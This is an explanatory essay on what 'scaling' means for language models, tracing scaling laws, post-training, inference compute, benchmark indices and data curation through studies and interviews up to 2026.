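# What counts as "just scaling" when data curation, post-training and inference compute drive AI gains

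## How a language model is made, and what "scale" first measured

The scaling hypothesis is the view that AI systems become more capable mainly because people make them bigger and train them on more data with more computation, and that new ideas about how to build or teach them matter much less. The view is an old one, but its best evidence came in 2020. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) showed that language models improve with size in a regular, predictable way. Since then, developers have kept enlarging their models, but they have also changed which text they train the models on, what further training they add, and how long a model works on a question before answering. People now disagree about whether this kind of progress supports the hypothesis, and much of the disagreement is about what "scaling" means. To follow it, readers need to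 know how developers make a language model and which part of that process the researchers measured in 2020.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Text enters the calculation as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and usually largest training stage, the network processes a very large body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the network would give the actual next token a higher probability. The network produced by pretraining is called the base model.

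Researchers score a base model by its pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. A probability of one half gives a score of 0.69 on that token, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. The loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average score over all the tokens of some text held back from training, and lower is better. It depends on the text and on how the text is split into tokens, so losses from different laboratories are seldom directly comparable.

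Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses. Kaplan and colleagues gave a rule of thumb for it. To make a prediction, the network spends about two operations per parameter on each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so for N parameters and D tokens the training compute C is

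C ≈ 6ND

Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan and colleagues trained many models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss falls as a power law in parameters, data and compute, provided that neither of the other two is limiting the model. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters, for instance, multiplied the loss by 0.95. For compute, the measured exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by roughly 11 per cent, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. These returns diminish steeply, but people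 were impressed by how regular the trends were, with some holding over more than seven orders of magnitude.

The paper defined scale as the number of parameters, the amount of data and the training compute. It found that performance depends strongly on scale and weakly on the network's shape. For example, the ratio of the network's width to its depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss.

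The experiments did not vary how the training data was selected. Every model learned from WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points of "karma", a rough sign that other readers found the link worthwhile. Nearly all the models were also transformers, the network design that most language models still use. When the team tried LSTMs, an older design, these matched the transformers on tokens early in a passage but fell behind on later ones. The choice of network design therefore mattered, even though adjusting a transformer's proportions made little difference.

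The 2020 paper also recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers mostly followed this advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and text should instead grow in equal proportion. They traced the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the parameter changes shrink during a run. The earlier work had used the same schedule for all its runs. A model measured partway through a long schedule performs worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so the earlier team underestimated how well short runs could perform, which biased its advice towards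 larger models.

Hoffmann's team fitted the results with a formula for the loss L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because what a person will write next is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for having a finite amount of text. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from their runs. Enlarging the model shrinks only the second term, so a developer who keeps adding parameters without adding text cannot get the loss below E plus the third term.

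To test the formula, Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On MMLU, a test of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, they reported 67.6 per cent for Chinchilla against 60.0 for Gopher. Chinchilla used no extra compute, so the correction had the same effect as adding some amount of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at large scale. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, questioned their confidence intervals. The doubt is understandable, because one of the three original methods put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, a very narrow range for a few hundred training runs.

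The resulting rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers now deliberately go far past the ratio, because a small model with a lot of training is cheap to use. These revisions have not changed the basic finding that loss falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute increase together.

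### The hypothesis claims more than the law

The scaling hypothesis goes beyond these laws, which relate three inputs to a prediction error. It is a claim about capability in general and about which factors matter more than others.

An important forerunner of the scaling hypothesis, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use growing computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. The best-known statement of the hypothesis is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020), an essay on GPT-3. It describes intelligence as "simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences" at a sufficient scale. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than its predecessor and otherwise much the same kind of system, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had specifically trained it to do. Gwern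 gave this ability more weight than the scaling curves.

The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate the two claims in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* Their weak version is that loss falls as a power law of compute. This is easy to refute in principle, because a flattening curve would be enough. Their strong version is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. They consider it unfalsifiable as it stands, because its supporters do not say in advance which abilities will appear, or when. That seems right about the version they describe, though a supporter could make it falsifiable by predicting that a particular ability will appear at a particular amount of compute.

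In their 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues also left open, as a question to investigate, whether lower loss would bring better performance on useful tasks, and they warned that smooth curves could hide abrupt changes in ability. Six years on, Raschka still stresses that loss does not measure success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well loss tracks the performance that users perceive. Loss and performance are therefore fairly well correlated, but this is an observation that does not follow from the power law, and it has to be checked again for each new kind of model.

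### How developers make and use a model today

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage are public (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The larger model in the family has 32 billion parameters.

Developers first select the training data by removing duplicates, filtering out poor text, and deciding how much of each kind of material to include. The Olmo team drew a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion, repeating the better documents more often.

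The team then pretrained the model on 5.5 trillion tokens, about 170 per parameter, which is more than eight times the Chinchilla ratio. By the 6ND rule, this took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, a little under twice Chinchilla's compute. Next came 100 billion tokens of "midtraining", heavy in mathematics, code and question-answering, and another 100 billion that included many long documents. The midtraining mix contained instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages, so a base model in 2025 had already been trained on much more than web pages.

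It still does not behave like an assistant. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, a base model has learned to predict the next token, and given a question it may simply carry on the text. Post-training is the name for all the training that changes this, and it usually has several parts:

- Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, shows the model requests paired with good answers and trains it to imitate them.
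- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's choices between pairs of answers. In the usual form a second model learns to predict those choices, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model rates highly. Olmo 3 used a cheaper descendant, direct preference optimisation, which learns straight from pairs of better and worse answers.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards sets the model tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code with tests, and reinforces the attempts that pass.

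After training, people use the model. During this phase, called inference, the parameters no longer change. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model that writes out a long chain of thought before its answer uses far more inference compute than one that replies at once. Many models can also use tools. The model writes a request, for example to search the web or run code, and the software around it, often called a harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's text. In Raschka's rough division of labour, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

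The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 cover only pretraining, not instruction tuning, RLHF, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, long reasoning or tools. They also take data selection as given. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on two other collections of text and found a similar way to divide the budget, but they did not set out to measure the value of better text.

Pretraining still took up most of the time spent training Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues put it at about 47 days, including midtraining and training on long documents, compared with 9 for post-training. They later ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors to produce an improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think. This extension used about 12 per cent as much processor time as the main pretraining run.

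### A common scale for capability

Pretraining loss leaves out most of these stages, so researchers usually compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. But good models soon score near the maximum on any one benchmark, and their scores no longer separate them clearly. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI, the current version uses 41 benchmarks.

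*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out a statistical method for placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model gets a capability value and each benchmark a difficulty value. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the two values, rising along an S-shaped curve and passing 50 per cent where they are equal. Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the method can estimate all the values together and compare two models even if they share no benchmark.

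The index's units are arbitrary: Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, with no upper limit. It intends a ten-point gain to mean the same anywhere on the scale. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scores about 147 by Epoch AI's estimate, and the highest score in Epoch AI's *Models* is 166, for an OpenAI model from September 2026. One number cannot describe a model fully. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that involves images. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, which inflates the index.

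The calculation does not include training compute. A model's ECI rises in the same way whether its developer bought more processors, picked better text or used more compute to generate each answer, so the index is useful for measuring progress but can't show what caused it.

The Olmo family shows why the explanation is hard. Its previous generation, OLMo 2, also included a 32-billion-parameter model with a very similar architecture. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Ettinger and colleagues report 31.0 per cent for the older base model and 43.8 for the newer one. After post-training, OLMo 2 Instruct scores 49.2 and Olmo 3.1 Think scores 96.2. On the 2024 AIME, a harder mathematics competition, they score 4.6 and 80.6. The newer post-trained model writes out long reasoning before it answers, so these scores mix the effects of better data, more reinforcement learning and more inference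 compute, with no change in the number of parameters. It is unclear whether a gain counts as scaling when it comes from a stage that the original laws did not measure.

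## How the word "scaling" came to cover more inputs

In 2020 "scale" had an exact meaning. Kaplan and colleagues used it for parameters, data and training compute, and worked out how these had to grow together. They found that a model eight times larger needed about five times as much text. The meaning then widened in steps, most of which can be dated. By early 2026 people also spoke of scaling reinforcement learning and scaling the time a model spends on an answer, and some counted better data as scaling too.

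### From three ingredients to three laws

The strong form of the hypothesis in Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* holds that once someone finds an architecture that keeps working as it grows, such as the attention mechanism in transformers, developers can simply train larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. Much of the essay's force came from how crude GPT-3 was. Gwern described an obsolete design, trained by the plainest available method on random dumps of web text, that still improved as forecast. The argument treated better text and better training methods as things that GPT-3's improvement had not required.

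The three-part definition was still in use four years later. In November 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, asked Anthropic's chief executive whether scaling meant bigger networks, more data and more compute. Amodei, who had co-written the 2020 paper, said yes. He compared the three to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, which stops when any one runs out. He added that Anthropic saw similar laws in post-training and in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. But he still seemed to separate scaling from other kinds of progress. He said that each time failure had been predicted, researchers would "find a way around or scaling just is the way around".

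In February 2025, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, published a blog post by Kari Briski, *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*, that counted three scaling laws. The first, pretraining scaling, is the 2020 law. The second, post-training scaling, holds that a pretrained model can improve further through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, distillation, synthetic data and other techniques. The third, test-time scaling or "long thinking", holds that a model gives better answers when it uses more inference compute. Briski estimated that a hard query takes over 100 times as much compute as a single quick pass.

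The post-training "law" fits oddly in this group because it has no formula and no single quantity to increase. Two of the techniques on Briski's list make a model smaller or cheaper to run. Pruning does this by removing parameters, and quantisation by storing them less precisely. Another technique, generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score, appears under both post-training and test time. Briski also estimated that post-training could take about 30 times as much compute as pretraining the original model. But that figure covers all the models that other organisations might derive from one base model, so it doesn't measure how much any one of them improves.

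Briski pointed out that each of the three laws creates demand for processors. The grouping makes sense for Nvidia, which can still sell processors to a customer who moves money from pretraining to reasoning. But demand would rise whether or not the gains followed a predictable curve. Nvidia was still naming the same three laws after a supercomputing conference in November 2025. *Scaling Laws (Plural)*, a set of online notes, credits its chief executive, Jensen Huang, with a fourth, "agentic scaling", for systems that carry out long tasks in many steps.

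### Sutskever's two ages

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, used the word more sparingly. In a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what other axes of scale there might be. Sutskever replied that the field had been in an age of research from 2012 to 2020, when people tinkered and looked for interesting results, and in an age of scaling from roughly 2020 to 2025.

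In those years, people scaled pretraining, which Sutskever called "a particular scaling recipe". Developers used compute and data to train a network of a suitable size, and they knew that increasing all three would give better results. Companies liked this because money spent on processors and text had a known return, whereas money spent on researchers might return nothing. But the supply of text is finite, and Sutskever doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do, although he was sure it would make a difference. He therefore expected a new age of research, this time with very large computers.

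He described reinforcement learning (RL) in two ways within a single answer. He first called the move from pretraining to RL a transition from one type of scaling to another, then said "I wouldn't even call it scaling". He objected that RL uses a great deal of compute while the model learns rather little from each attempt, so developers ought to ask whether they could use the compute more productively. He thought that if someone found a whole new way to train models, it would be ambiguous whether to call that scaling or simply using one's resources. Both of his descriptions seem fair, because developers were using more compute for RL, and RL is a different kind of training from pretraining.

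The philosopher Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) draws the line a little earlier, dating the era of pretraining to 2018–2023. In that period, OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Ord quotes Amodei's much milder account of what came next, in which "the underlying thing that is being scaled changes a bit" every once in a while. Ord argues that pretraining and reinforcement learning differ so much that old expectations about progress may no longer hold.

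### Amodei's seven items

In *We are near the end of the exponential*, from February 2026, Patel asked Amodei what the scaling hypothesis now was. Three years earlier, Patel said, public trends had shown how loss improved over many orders of magnitude of compute. He said that RL had no publicly known law of that kind, and that it wasn't clear whether RL was supposed to teach a model particular skills or a general ability to learn.

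Amodei answered that he held the same hypothesis as in 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He had not meant it for language models in particular. Researchers at the time were also working on robotics and on game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, and some treated reasoning as a separate problem from language. The document's thesis, which he likened to Sutton's later *Bitter Lesson*, was that clever new techniques matter very little and a few other things matter a lot. He thought he had listed seven:

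1. The amount of raw compute.
2. The quantity of data.
3. The quality and distribution of the data, which needs to be broad.
4. How long training lasts.
5. An objective function, meaning the score that training tries to improve, that "can scale to the moon".
6. Normalisation, or something close to it.
7. Conditioning, which like normalisation keeps the arithmetic of training stable, so that the compute flows smoothly.

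Next-token prediction is one objective of the kind Amodei had in mind. Reinforcement learning is another, because the model has a goal and training rewards it for reaching that goal. He included both the objective rewards of mathematics and code and the more subjective ones of RLHF. RL therefore needed no new item on the list. By his account, developers had added a second phase of training, but the hypothesis had not changed.

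He also said that RL shows the same scaling as pretraining. Other companies had reported that scores on mathematics contests rise log-linearly with the length of training, and Anthropic had found the same on a wide variety of RL tasks. He expected RL to generalise as its tasks broadened, as pretraining had when its data broadened. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow body of literary text, and models of that period generalised poorly. Generalisation came with GPT-2, which was trained on a wide scrape of the web. RL, he said, had begun with mathematics competitions and moved on to code and then to many other tasks.

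Both trends are regular, but they follow different laws. In a log-linear trend, each tenfold increase in training adds roughly the same number of points to a score. Since a score cannot pass 100 per cent, the line has to bend eventually. The pretraining law is a power law for an error. Kaplan's team saw no bend in it over the range they measured, although they noted that it too must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

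Kaplan's team also had evidence that improvements carried over to other kinds of text, and Amodei did not offer similar evidence for RL. They trained on one collection of web text and tested on other collections, including books and Wikipedia. Loss on the other collections was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell in step with loss on the kind of text used in training. A matching result for RL would show that training on mathematics improves performance on, say, legal drafting by a predictable amount. Amodei expects broader training to produce something like this, but Ord suspects that RL will deepen the abilities developers train and do less for the rest. He estimates that each token late in pretraining gives the model about three bits of new information, whereas a pass-or-fail task gives at most one bit per attempt, and an attempt may run to more than 10,000 tokens. He concedes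 that these figures limit what a model could learn and do not measure what it does learn.

### Three readings of "just scaling"

People who say that AI progress is "just scaling" may mean any of three things, and these differ in what they rule out.

On the narrow reading, progress comes from more parameters, more text and more compute, with the recipe held fixed. This turns the 2020 definition into a claim about what drives progress. A supporter can accept that filtering or instruction tuning helps a little, but the reading is incompatible with large gains from a changed recipe at the same model size, or at least with such gains making up most of the total. It is wrong if recipe changes account for most of the improvement since GPT-3, and it would also be wrong if larger models stopped getting better. Even if recipe changes did account for most of the improvement, the power law for loss could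 be perfectly accurate, because it describes results under a fixed recipe and not how often developers change it.

On the intermediate reading, scaling includes any gain that grows predictably with an input that money can buy. RL compute and inference compute qualify if their curves hold up. The reading would be wrong if the large advances came from occasional discoveries, each giving a single jump that further spending could not extend. It would also be wrong about any input whose returns were erratic or ended soon after people began to buy it. Sutskever's remark about low-risk investment describes the reading's appeal quite well, because a company that has a curve can decide how much to spend before it knows what its researchers will think of.

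Amodei holds the broad reading, in which a few general inputs, including data quality and a scalable objective, matter far more than clever methods. Its old rival is the "weak scaling hypothesis", which Gwern attributed to DeepMind. On that view, researchers would have to invent the right algorithms for general intelligence piece by piece, somewhat like rebuilding a mammal's brain module by module. Each piece might scale well, but somebody would have to design it first. If reasoning, for example, had turned out to need a purpose-built component that general training could not replace, that would have been strong evidence against the broad reading. Sutskever thinks models generalise dramatically worse than people, and if the remedy is a new way of learning, that could also count against the broad reading.

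### Why a longer list makes a weaker claim

If a large increase in each of four inputs (parameters, text, RL compute and inference compute) either improves results or doesn't, there are 16 possible combinations of outcomes. The claim that more parameters improve results is false in eight of them, while the claim that increasing at least one of the four inputs improves results is false only in the one where none of them helps. The broader claim is therefore much less impressive when it turns out to be true.

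Joining the inputs with "and" makes the claim bolder. "More of A, more of B, more of C and more of D each improve results" is false in 15 of the 16 cases. Nvidia's three laws, taken at face value, are a claim of this kind. The claim becomes weaker when people use such a list to explain results they already have. If pretraining gains shrink and reasoning gains grow, a supporter can cite the reasoning gains as evidence that scaling continues. If pretraining gains recover, the supporter can cite those instead. The "and" has then become an "or", and the claim is weaker still if people can add a fifth input after seeing what worked. Naming the inputs, and roughly how much each should improve results, before the results come in would prevent this.

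### Was the hypothesis broad from the start?

Amodei would answer this charge by saying that he added nothing to the list. If RL and data quality were already on it in 2017, their later success confirms the hypothesis.

There is decent evidence that Amodei held the broad view before RL became a large part of training, and did not invent it in 2026 to accommodate RL. Patel interviewed him for *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* in August 2023, more than a year before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Amodei described the same document in that interview, and his list already included the quality of data and the choice of loss function, with RL as one option. He also recalled wondering in 2020 whether it would be more efficient to do as much RL as pretraining than to keep enlarging the model.

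It is harder to establish what the document said in 2017, because Amodei had still not published it at the time of the 2023 interview and his two accounts of it differ. In 2023 he included the number of parameters and what he called symmetries, meaning that the architecture has to suit the structure of the data. He did not mention training time, and he had forgotten one item. His 2026 list included training time but not parameters or symmetries. He had said in 2023 that the list was only meant to give a sense of what matters, and that there could be nine factors or five. That is reasonable for a working memo, but it means the list can't exclude very much.

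The missing item about architecture matters because architecture is an obvious place to look for new ideas. In 2023 Patel had asked Amodei whether talk of scaling undersold the transformer. Amodei replied that the older LSTM networks cut a model off from the distant past, so that compute could not flow freely, and that transformers removed the blockage. He therefore considered them "kind of within" the hypothesis, although he couldn't remember whether the transformer paper had come out when he wrote the document. But one can describe almost any successful invention afterwards as the removal of an obstacle. In the same interview he said that if progress hit a wall, he would suspect the architecture or the next-word objective, and that he would turn to some form of RL for the objective. A plateau in pretraining would thus have refuted the narrow reading of the hypothesis but not the broad one.

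The phrase "quality of data" can be stretched at least as far. Reddit users' votes had already shaped the text used in the 2020 experiments. Developers can go further and pay mathematicians to write model solutions or lawyers to mark draft contracts. At the extreme, a training set with an expert's answer to every question in an exam is very high-quality data for that exam. If all of this counts as better data, then nearly any human contribution that reaches the model as examples is consistent with the hypothesis that clever human contributions hardly matter.

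Amodei's requirement that the distribution be broad limits this. The crammed exam fails the requirement, and so does a collection of tasks if training on it improves only those tasks. Because of the requirement, the broad reading predicts that varied training produces abilities nobody specifically trained. Very little could count against the hypothesis otherwise. The 2020 paper also had a good reason for leaving quality out, since a scaling law needs quantities. Tokens are easy to count, but data quality has no agreed unit.

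### Three questions for each source of gain

Calling a technique "scaling" tells us little about it, so it is more useful to ask the same three questions about every technique that has improved AI systems since 2020.

**Do returns grow predictably with the input?** The input has to be a quantity that a developer can increase, and a curve fitted to small amounts of it should predict the results of larger amounts. Pretraining compute meets this standard for loss. Nvidia's post-training law, as Briski states it, does not, because "more fine-tuning, pruning and distillation" is not a quantity. The intermediate reading depends on the answer to this question, which may differ between loss and test scores.

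**Is the input general, or specific to a task?** The broad reading of "scaling" holds only if most of the gains come from general inputs. Web text improved models on thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, whereas a set of exercises in one spreadsheet program might improve only work in that program. Sutskever said that developers had not needed to think hard about which data to use for pretraining, but that RL forces them to choose, and some draw inspiration from the tests on which they want to look good. His account of pretraining is too simple for 2025, when the Olmo team was filtering and weighting its text with some care, but his worry about RL is serious.

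If more of the old recipe would have delivered the same gain, the new method saved compute, and one can ask how much. Sutskever's example is the value function, which estimates partway through a long attempt whether it is going well, so the model can learn before the final result. He expects value functions to make RL more efficient but thinks RL could reach the same results without them, only more slowly. In other cases, no amount of the old recipe would have delivered the gain. In Hoffmann's formula, for example, developers who add parameters but no text cannot push the loss below a certain floor.

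People disagree even about whether the transformer mainly saved compute. Gwern thought that older recurrent networks would probably have worked too, with more compute. Amodei said in 2023 that the slope of the scaling curve would have been different with an LSTM. If so, the transformer's saving grows with scale, and at some point the older design becomes impractical. Nobody is likely to train an LSTM at the scale of a current frontier model to settle this, so researchers usually have to estimate the answer from much smaller runs. The estimate then depends on whether the gap between the two methods stays the same as the models grow.

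## Data curation and synthetic data

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 count every token the same, but developers have never quite treated text that way. OpenAI filtered the web text it used to train GPT-3, though Gwern described the data as random dumps. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the team trained a classifier to tell books, Wikipedia and WebText from raw web pages, favoured the pages that scored well, and removed near-duplicates. Cleaning data was still unfashionable when the pseudonymous commentator roon (2022) wrote that the scale of data mattered more than most other things and that researchers were training on barely filtered scrapes. Developers now discard most of the data they collect and use other models to write some of the training text.

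### From a web scrape to a training corpus

Many large corpora begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that comes out in snapshots. FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens, is a good example of what happens next. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) and *GneissWeb* (2025), which restates the recipe, describe roughly these steps:

1. A program extracts the readable text from each saved page and discards the page code.
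2. Cheap rules remove obvious rubbish. FineWeb's developers dropped adult sites on a blocklist, kept pages that a small language classifier scored at 0.65 or more for English, and removed pages that repeated themselves too much.
3. Another program finds near-copies with a method called MinHash. It reduces each page to a short signature, and pages that share most of their phrases get similar signatures, so nobody has to compare every pair of pages in full. FineWeb's developers did this separately for each of 96 snapshots.
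4. Further rules, some from an older corpus called C4 and some new, remove more poor pages.
5. For a stricter version called FineWeb-Edu, a classifier scores pages for educational value. Its developers trained it on grades that another language model, Llama 3 70B, had given to example pages. Keeping pages that score at least 3 leaves 1.3 trillion tokens, and lowering the bar to 2 leaves 5.4 trillion.

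Filtering discards much of the raw web data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) measured how much of a Common Crawl sample remained after different filters. An English filter alone left 28 per cent, the rules used to build the RefinedWeb corpus left 13 per cent, and DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier, left 2.1 per cent.

Which text counts as high quality depends on the classifier. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which selects for educational text, with the DCLM classifier, which favours informative text. Of the 1,000 web domains that each picked most often, only 368 were on both lists.

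Developers must decide how much of each source to use. The Olmo 3 team (Ettinger and colleagues) built a 150-billion-token version of its mix for experiments. It kept collections of task-like data out of pretraining, partly because they affect benchmark scores so much that they could hide differences between the other sources. Much of this work is routine comparison. For *DataDecide* (Magnusson, 2025), the Allen Institute trained models of 14 sizes on 25 corpora. Of any two corpora, the one that did better with 150-million-parameter models also did better with billion-parameter models about 80 per cent of the time. Fitted scaling laws did not predict the better corpus more accurately than this simple ranking.

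### How much better data is worth

In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and Han tried to separate the value of better data from that of better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe (such as the architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule) and one public corpus. For 2019 they used GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of text selected by Reddit votes, much as WebText was. For 2025 they used OLMo 2's recipe and UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered corpus.

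They trained combinations of recipe and corpus from scratch, with compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, and looked for the best model size in each case. Since losses on different corpora aren't comparable, they scored the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. They then calculated the compute-equivalent gain of each change, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to reach the same score without the change.

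At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data gave a gain of 12.0 and the newer model recipe a gain of 3.7. The gain from data seems to come from which pages were used for training, and probably had little to do with the amount of text. The Chinchilla rule pairs a budget of 10¹⁹ operations with a model of about 290 million parameters and 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText already had that many tokens.

The two kinds of improvement were largely independent. Patel and Han trained all 49 pairings of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations, and adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the corpus explained 88 per cent of the variance in scores. They measured the joint compute saving as 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15 over six years, well below the 44 obtained by multiplying the separate savings of 12.0 and 3.7. The effects on scores can be additive even when the compute savings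 do not multiply, because each further point may require a different amount of compute.

Patel and Han caution against generalizing too far from these numbers. Their largest budget was about one sixty-thousandth of Chinchilla's. They think model research contributed mainly by making very large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, and small runs would not reveal that. The results also depend on the benchmark. The Pile, a varied corpus that includes medical papers, patents and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A coding benchmark might have ranked the corpora differently.

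Beren Millidge had expected a result of this kind a year earlier, in the August 2025 essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Forecasters often divide AI progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything compute doesn't explain. Millidge argued that much of this remainder is better data. His main example was Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. He compared the change to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores, because developers have moved from training on random web pages to training on text that closely matches the tasks they measure, or as he put it, "cynically: the evals".

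He admitted that he had no detailed evidence, and the Qwen3 example is weaker than it looks because its dataset was larger as well as better. But he proposed the right test, which is to train old and new architectures on both old and new data at fixed compute. Patel and Han ran a small version of that test and got the result he expected.

Others have moved towards the same view. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concedes that most software progress might come from better data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay by a writer with no experience of training language models, considers nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks at about one six-hundredth of the cost. The essay credits better data with a factor of 8, but this is one of several guesses chosen to multiply to 600. *On the Origin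 of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) instead attributes most of the efficiency gains it measures to the move from LSTMs to transformers, which came before Patel and Han's starting point.

### What size alone fails to predict

Another way to judge the importance of data is to see how well size predicts existing models' scores. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 92 open base models released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They trained one statistical predictor on parameter and token counts alone, and another that also used facts about each model's architecture and data, such as the percentage of code in its training text.

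The extra facts reduced the prediction error on every benchmark, by between 3 per cent on a set of mathematics questions and 28 per cent on Lambada, a language-modelling test. On some benchmarks, size still accounted for most of the total reduction in error. On one version of MMLU, guessing the median score for every model gave an average error of 12.25 percentage points. Using size cut the error to 3.97, and adding everything else cut it to 3.54.

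Those reductions come from data and architecture together, although Liu and colleagues found that architectural choices unrelated to size had only minor effects. The share of code in the training data mattered more. A share of 15 to 25 per cent seemed the best compromise between programming and ordinary language tasks, and training runs with 460-million-parameter models largely supported this range.

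The study may understate the value of data because its categories were broad. For example, it recorded how much of a corpus came from the web but not how well the developers had filtered it. Newer models also tend to be trained on both more tokens and better ones, so a predictor based only on token count can capture some of the benefit of quality. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research on pruning (dropping the less useful examples from a training set), a 2022 paper by Sorscher and others, for the finding that filtering improves performance beyond what scaling alone gives.

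### Large models need less filtering

Patel and Han suspected that their gain from data would shrink in larger models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Mohri and colleagues have now found fairly direct evidence for this. They took a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of several sizes on each, repeating the text for as long as it helped. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually gave the lowest loss.

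The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens of this sample, so its models trained on the same text many times. This repetition is a drawback of filtering when text is scarce. The larger models also coped with plainly bad text. Adding documents with their words in random order improved the 330-million-parameter model in most cases, perhaps because a scrambled sentence about Paris still links "Paris" with "France".

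The team estimated that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl pool would beat training on the RefinedWeb selection at about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs today. They extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it is believable that the full pool would eventually win. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a similar trend without repeating any text. Keeping only the top 3 per cent of documents worked best on small compute budgets, and looser filters overtook it as compute grew.

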